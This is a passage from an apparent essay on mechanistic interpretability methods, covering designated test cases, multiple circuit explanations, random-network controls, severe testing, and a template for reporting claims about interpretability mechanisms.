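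Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Some of this advantage may come from the method rather than from the causal role of the features. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of classifier on activations that carry the variable and on activations that do not. The activations that carry the variable scored higher in seven of the ten settings, but clearly lower in one, a rewording of the indirect object prompts (0.665 against 0.749).

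The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues compared many models, and a by-product of training can reveal which rule a model learned. Huang and colleagues compared prompts given to one model, so they needed to know whether its mechanism was working on each prompt. They also predicted only whether the model would be right, not what it would say when wrong. The line-breaking illusion was a more specific success for a causal account.

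### Rivals a designated case can and cannot remove

The bracket strings illustrate which rival explanations a designated case can eliminate. If a researcher claims that a model follows the nesting rule, three possible rivals are that it follows the counting rule, that it follows the first-symbol rule, or that it answers False to any string unlike the True ones in its training data. The last is a reasonable suspicion. Li and colleagues note that models tend to label the separating strings False at the start of training, probably because the False training strings are much more varied.

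| String | Nesting | Counting | First symbol | False if unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)(` | False | True | False | False |
| `())(` | False | True | True | False |
| 20 opening brackets, then 20 closing | True | True | True | False |

If the model answers False to `)(`, this counts against the counting rule but not against the first-symbol rule. No separating string that starts with a closing bracket can distinguish the nesting rule from the first-symbol rule. `())(` can, but it does not rule out the last rival. Nor does any of the 1,000 separating strings, because the nesting rule labels them all False. Ruling out that rival requires a True string that is unlikely to be in the training data. The deeply nested string in the last row would do, even though it cannot distinguish the nesting rule from the counting rule.

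Some rival mechanisms give the same answer to every string, so no designated case can distinguish them. For example, one way to apply the nesting rule is to read from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one, and to answer True if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. Another is to keep deleting adjacent pairs, `()`, and to answer True if nothing remains. Their answers differ only if one mechanism has a limit that the other lacks. A network that could do only three rounds of deletion would wrongly reject `(((())))`, while one that kept a running total would accept it.

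Researchers can look inside the model to distinguish procedures that produce the same outputs, for example by trying to find a running total and change it. But evidence from inside a model can also fit several accounts.

### Many explanations of one network

An explanation is identifiable if only one satisfies the agreed criteria. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The study approached it from both directions:

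- **Circuit first.** It found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. It then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with their activations. There were 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** It tested only two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to be true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then requires either. Both matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and between them they did so in 159 different ways.

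XOR has four possible inputs, and each of these explanations predicts the correct output for all four. Inputs between 0 and 1 might distinguish some of the circuits, since different parts of a network may respond differently to 0.5. They could not distinguish two labellings of the same circuit, because relabelling the neurons doesn't change the circuit's output.

In the study, increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

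However, different circuits may implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C. The circuits varied with how common the tokens were, but connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests can detect a difference, as they did in small transformers that used separate components for two rules. In contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* found that its circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to check what different circuits do before counting them as rival explanations.

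The problem may be worst for model errors, the most likely source of designated cases. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Many errors are close decisions, as were GPT-2 small's errors in identifying indirect objects. If the pattern holds for such errors, many different circuits may reproduce the same one.

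### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the type of situation. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to find.

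Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had randomised. In many settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. The average score did not show that features in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few, or that they did not become more abstract in later layers as they did in trained models.

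A wrong mechanism can also yield correct predictions when researchers match a network to an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it if the translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, each layer still contains all the information about the input, so a sufficiently flexible translation can find whatever the algorithm needs. In the paper's experiments on indirect object identification, complicated translations gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy even on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model.

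Restricting the translation to linear ones avoids the problem, but assumes that models represent things linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though small networks trained on artificial tasks do have non-linear representations. A behavioural test with a few ordinary prompts would also have refuted the claim that a model with random weights runs the algorithm, because the algorithm names the right person and the model does not.

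Méloux and colleagues propose comparing each finding with what the same method finds in randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the real network, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

They trained simple classifiers on the activations of BERT, an older language model, and of 20 randomised copies. At every layer, the classifiers trained on BERT detected whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but never significantly better than those trained on the copies. For parts of speech, they did significantly better than the copies only at the middle layers. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, and if one copy does as well as BERT, *p* rises to 0.095. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing.

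Some methods pass this kind of control. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method for finding computations in which each output feature depends on few input features, and it found much sparser dependencies in trained models than in randomised ones. But the control rules out only one alternative explanation, that the finding does not depend on training. Méloux and colleagues themselves call it a very low bar. A sign-matching head could easily pass it without applying the nesting rule.

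### Realist and instrumentalist readings

The conclusion that a successful prediction supports also depends on what the explanation is for. Scientific realists hold that successful theories describe things that exist, including things nobody can observe directly, whereas instrumentalists hold that a theory need only predict what people can observe. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side and cite Duhem in support. They consider hierarchical structure a useful part of a scientific description of the model if it predicts what the model does, whether or not the heads that reveal it help produce that behaviour. They point out that geneticists also use correlations, such as the link between red hair and tolerance of painkillers, without first tracing the cause.

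On a realist reading, the same prediction matters because its success would be surprising if the model lacked the proposed mechanism. How surprising depends on what the rival mechanisms predict. A model's False answer to `())(` is evidence that it follows the nesting rule rather than the counting rule, but not that it keeps a running total rather than deleting pairs.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations. Physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues are similarly pragmatic and deny that a network has a single correct explanation. They still hold that some explanations are objectively better than others once researchers have fixed which questions an explanation must answer, which forms it may take and how to measure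 its errors.

The choice between the readings matters in practice. A developer who wants to know which of several bracket models follows the nesting rule can look for sign-matching heads and will usually be right. But removing those heads to stop a model from following the rule would make it follow the rule more closely. Similarly, Galle needed only a position to find Neptune in 1846, but an astronomer looking for it a century later would have needed the right orbit.

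A claim that a particular head carries out a particular step is a realist claim, since it is about what the component does. To defend it against rival explanations that predict the same outputs, researchers have to intervene on the head. Li and colleagues' results suggest doing this on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

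## The argument for making designated cases a requirement

A false mechanism can earn a high average score, and a component that works against a behaviour can still predict it. Researchers therefore need a standard for deciding when to accept a mechanistic claim. One candidate is that every such claim should have to pass designated cases. The argument for this is short:

1. A test supports a claim only to the extent that the claim would probably have done worse on it if the claim were false.
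2. False mechanistic claims often do no worse than true ones on aggregate scores over ordinary inputs.
3. False mechanistic claims often do worse on designated cases.
4. Researchers should therefore accept a mechanistic claim only if it passes designated cases.

The premises mostly hold up, but the conclusion is too strong because it covers some claims that do not need such a test and others that no designated case could test.

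### Whether only severe tests give support

Vilas and colleagues proposed severe tests for interpretability in 2024. They advise researchers to ask how likely their method would be to show that a mechanism is absent. Their running example is factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". One hypothesis is that middle-layer MLPs store pairs of vectors, where one responds to the subject (France) and the other promotes related attributes (Paris). Finding such pairs is good evidence for this hypothesis only if researchers would not also find them in an untrained model and no other plausible mechanism would produce them.

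Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, suggest that an explanation can also be credible for other reasons. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The list includes simplicity and unification (connecting many separate observations). If they are right, a claim could deserve some belief without passing a severe test.

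This weakens the first premise only slightly, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that an explanation must be falsifiable to be valid. The other virtues help researchers choose between valid explanations. Simplicity may matter most when rival explanations predict the same output on every input, as with the two ways of checking nested brackets. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity.

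### What an average can expose

One piece of evidence for the second premise is that the empty claim that GPT-2 small always names the indirect object agrees with the model more often than four circuits for the task do. *Dmitry's Koan*, a blog post about precision in interpretability, gives a larger-scale example. Knowing only which words tend to follow the previous two or three could account for almost all the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model, but nobody would accept this as an explanation of Llama.

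When the average faithfulness score ranks the worse of two circuits higher, relying on it can also lead to a large loss of performance. For one search method under zero ablation, Geng and colleagues found that choosing by the score in such cases lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

But an average over well-chosen interventions can be severe. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B. It outputs 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X and either node would be enough. Suppose three researchers claim that the network uses only A, only B, or both. The usual test sets whatever an account leaves out to 0, and all three accounts pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit makes matters worse, since it eliminates the correct account and leaves the other two tied.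 Setting one node at a time to 0 solves the problem:

| | No intervention | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account: only A | X | 0 | X |
| Account: only B | X | X | 0 |
| Account: both | X | X | X |
| The network | X | X | X |

If X is 1 half the time and each column counts equally, "only A" agrees with the network on five trials in six, or 83%, so it would fail with a pass mark of 95%. But if each intervention made up only 1% of the trials, "only A" would score 99.5% and pass. How severe a test the average is therefore depends on how much weight it gives to trials on which the accounts disagree.

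The example supports the second premise, which concerns ordinary inputs, but is a counterexample to the conclusion. All three accounts predict the same output for both possible inputs, so no designated case can distinguish between them, but a simple intervention can.

### What a single input can expose

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish has to mark the doctor's gender, and the model writes the masculine "El doctor". One neuron determines whether the output is masculine. In the simplified training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might detect either doctors or men, and only an unusual input would show which.

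More sentences like the training data would fit both readings. A sentence that makes clear the doctor is a woman would distinguish them, because the neuron should make the model write "el doctor" there only if it detects doctors. The difference matters when correcting the model, because removing a neuron that detects doctors might remove a bias, but removing one that detects men would damage correct translations.

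*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that a circuit's agreement with the model on one input is very limited evidence that the two use the same algorithm. As a search adds connections, the circuit can start and stop agreeing with the model on that input several times. This is a good reason not to judge a circuit by an arbitrary prompt or by only one designated case. The paper also points out that a circuit cannot have the model's algorithm unless it matches the model's behaviour across the task, so designated cases can supplement an average but not replace it.

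The third premise also depends on somebody having thought of the right rival. Sometimes the rivals are obvious, but nobody has run a test to distinguish them. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of the online standards for circuit claims, classifies the docstring circuit as "underdetermined" for this reason. The model might track which name belongs to which argument, or it might copy from a fixed position regardless of the name. Both accounts fit the published experiments, and nobody has tested prompts on which they predict different outputs.

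Such prompts are easy to write. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size" and "file", in that order, but its documentation skips "load" and starts with "size". A model that tracks names should continue with "file", the next argument, whereas a model that always copies the second argument into the second entry should write "size" again.

### Anomalies from outside the mechanism

A circuit might correctly explain how a model succeeds even if something else in the model causes its errors. Vilas and colleagues mention two reasons a model might fail to recall a fact: the fact was missing from the training data, or the wording of the prompt stopped the model from producing it. They presume that these failures have different mechanisms and expect a good account of recall to distinguish them.

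This objection is fair if researchers state in advance which inputs their claim covers. They should define this scope by features of the input, such as the sentence template, and not by whether the model answers correctly. If a claim covers only the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right, the empty claim matches the model's answers on all of them, so a match cannot test the mechanism. The objection would also have been a weak defence of the indirect object circuit, because many of the errors that Zhang and colleagues traced passed through the circuit's own heads.

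Researchers can also test the limits of a claim. *Verdict Tier 5*, the highest grade of evidence in Mechanistic Validity, requires them to show that the mechanism fails on cases just outside the claim's stated scope. A researcher who attributes an anomaly to another component should predict that disabling that component will restore the expected answer, then check.

### Noise and precision

Another objection is that an interpretation of a network shouldn't have to explain every accidental detail. *Dmitry's Koan* argues that researchers can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. Networks can use spare capacity to memorise individual training examples, and a useful interpretation must be able to ignore the circuits that do this. Testing on held-out text does not cleanly separate memorised details from general mechanisms, because a passage of obscure fan fiction posted a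 few dozen times may appear in both the training and test data.

One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues suggests where to draw the line. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they want explanations to be "hard to vary". In their version, this means that no small change to an explanation *E* would increase

$$hv(E) = \log Acc(E) - k(E)$$

where *Acc(E)* is the probability that the explanation gives to the data and *k(E)* is its complexity. Suppose a claim gives a model's odd answer a probability of 5%, and adding an exception to the claim would raise this to 95%. With logarithms to base 2, the gain is log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits. If it takes 10 bits to describe the exception, it costs more than it gains, and the researcher should leave the answer unexplained. If the same exception covers ten independent odd answers, it gains about 42 bits and belongs in the explanation.

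A requirement based on designated cases should therefore use anomalies that recur across related inputs, such as 9.11 and 9.9 and similar pairs of numbers. Researchers could also look for the anomaly in earlier versions of the model. *Dmitry's Koan* proposes repeating interpretability experiments on weaker versions, such as copies saved during training, to find the level of performance at which a result holds. An anomaly that appears only in the final version is more likely to be a memorised detail.

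Ignoring a detail is risky if that detail can occasionally change the output. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) calls for methods that limit how much the discarded detail can matter. It aims to adapt renormalisation, a framework physicists use to average out fine detail while preserving a system's large-scale behaviour. This is still a research agenda, and the paper acknowledges that it may yield only diagnostics for when researchers can safely ignore the detail. In the meantime, a designated case can at least show that a detail matters, if restoring it changes the answer.

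### Uses that need an average, or a guarantee

Some people only need good performance on average. Lee and colleagues mention Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders for computer code. Strengthening its features for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved a model's performance on examples that required them, which is enough for someone who wants that improvement. Vilas and colleagues similarly defend incomplete "mechanistic sketches" as useful steps in research.

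Even then, the average has to come from the kind of input the developer cares about. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text. It failed to generalise when the same model processed web text.

Designated cases are not enough for other uses. The blog post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* proposes that researchers establish, for example, that part of a model cannot bypass a safeguard unless a specific internal condition holds. If a developer tests the safeguard on 1,000 random inputs and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which could still mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Designated cases might find a failure sooner, but passing them would not prove that none exists. The post therefore calls for formal methods, which prove that a statement holds for every input in a limited domain.

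Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a method of this kind called compact proofs. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a figure closer to the true accuracy. Running the model on every input would give the exact accuracy, but this takes far more computation and requires no understanding. Nobody yet knows how to get informative results from compact proofs on much larger models. The proofs also guarantee only average accuracy, so a proof that a model is at least 99% accurate leaves open what it does on the other 1% of inputs, where its errors are.

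### Behaviours without convenient anomalies

A requirement might also push researchers towards studying behaviours in which the model makes a striking error, because a model that performs a task perfectly makes no errors to explain.

However, a designated case does not have to be an error. A deeply nested bracket string can separate two accounts even if the model labels it correctly. Researchers can also construct unusual inputs, as Gurnee and colleagues did by inserting @@ into ordinary prose. Mechanistic Validity's example for its highest grade is a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Researchers concluded that the transformer represents the numbers as waves. This account implied that the model's confidence would rise and fall at regular intervals, and it did.

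The requirement would still favour some topics over others. It is much easier to invent an input that separates two rival accounts of how a model does arithmetic than two accounts of how it recognises a harmful request. In the second case, both accounts may fail to imply a definite answer. If journals rejected every claim without a designated case, researchers would have a reason to avoid the harder topics. They could instead publish a weaker claim and say which rivals they have not tested.

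### Claims of different strength and scope

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note several recent calls for interpretability to meet higher scientific standards. Lee and colleagues' standard is that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judged four families of methods against it:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
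|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts that experts have chosen | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Classifiers trained on activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards, although the ratings are the authors' judgements and the table leaves out circuits. Rating methods this way is also odd, because one method can support claims of very different strength. A classifier may give good evidence that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but little evidence that the model uses it.

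Mechanistic Validity grades individual claims instead. Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria — Layer C* lists 27 criteria in five groups, and a claim's grade depends on the group in which its evidence is weakest. There are five grades:

- **Proposed.** The claim is precise enough to test, and researchers have made at least one measurement.
- **Causally suggestive.** Disrupting the mechanism affects the behaviour more than disrupting a random one of the same size.
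- **Mechanistically supported.** The mechanism is also enough to produce the behaviour, and disrupting it affects other behaviours much less.
- **Triangulated.** Methods with different assumptions agree, and researchers have confirmed at least two of three or more testable predictions.
- **Validated within scope.** The account is complete for a stated range of inputs, and a new numerical prediction has succeeded.

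Only the top two grades require successful predictions of this sort. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V2 — Level–Evidence Match* adds that researchers must weaken a claim if they lack the evidence its wording requires. In its example, a claim that an MLP in GPT-2 small causes subject–verb agreement must meet four criteria. The evidence partly meets one and leaves the other three open, so the researchers may say only that the MLP represents something associated with agreement.

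Applying such criteria still takes judgement. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the indirect object circuit as causally suggestive and close to the next grade. It calls the evidence for the interpretation "strong" overall, even though it rates the exclusion of alternatives as weak and the framework requires a claim to meet every criterion in a group. A checklist may also omit rival explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for circuits that includes random baselines, new data and stability, but no check of whether a different algorithm would pass the same tests. The paper does not present its list as exhaustive.

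Grading claims by strength suggests a better conclusion, which is that researchers who assert one mechanism over a named rival should have to report a test that the rival would probably fail. If the two mechanisms predict different outputs on an input that researchers can construct, the test should include designated cases. If they differ only inside the model, the test should use interventions.

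| Claim | Designated cases needed? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 matters for this task | No | Ablation, compared with ablating random heads |
| These 26 heads are enough to choose the right name on these templates | No | Average performance on new prompts, under several kinds of ablation |
| Head 9.9 is a name mover | Sometimes | Its weights, its behaviour on other inputs, and cases where another role predicts a different output |
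| The model detects, suppresses and copies | Yes, against rivals that predict different outputs | Designated cases, plus interventions on each step |
| The model never fails in this way on these inputs | Useful but not enough | A proof, or a test of every input |

This version of the requirement withstands the objections. An average can still count as a severe test, researchers can exclude anomalies by stating a scope, and someone who claims only that a method works on average doesn't have to do anything extra. The requirement still applies to the many published claims that describe a role or an algorithm.

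### A reporting template

A short table would let readers check whether a claim has met this requirement. It needs to list the claim, its scope, the rivals, the cases, the auxiliary assumptions, the pass mark and the result.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty* asks researchers to name the model, the task and prompts, the experimental conditions, and what they have not tested. This prevents them from presenting a result about GPT-2 small as a claim about "transformers". *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state their auxiliary assumptions. McCann argues that a numerical pass mark stops researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

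The example below fills in the template for the untested question about the docstring circuit. Its pass mark allows for two slips in ten.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model finds the last argument named in the documentation and writes the one that follows it in the function |
| Scope | The four-layer docstring model, on Python functions with four or more arguments; no other models or programming languages tested |
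| Rivals | The model copies the second argument into the second entry, whatever the first entry says |
| Cases | Ten new functions; the documentation starts with the second argument in five and the third in five, and the claim and the rival predict different names in all ten |
| Auxiliary assumptions | The full model runs without ablation; the answer is the argument with the highest logit; the model still ranks an argument first when the documentation skips one |
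| Pass mark | The claim predicts at least eight of the ten answers; the same mark applies to the rival, and if neither reaches it, both fail |
| Result | All ten answers, the score for each account, and any case the researchers dropped, with the reason |
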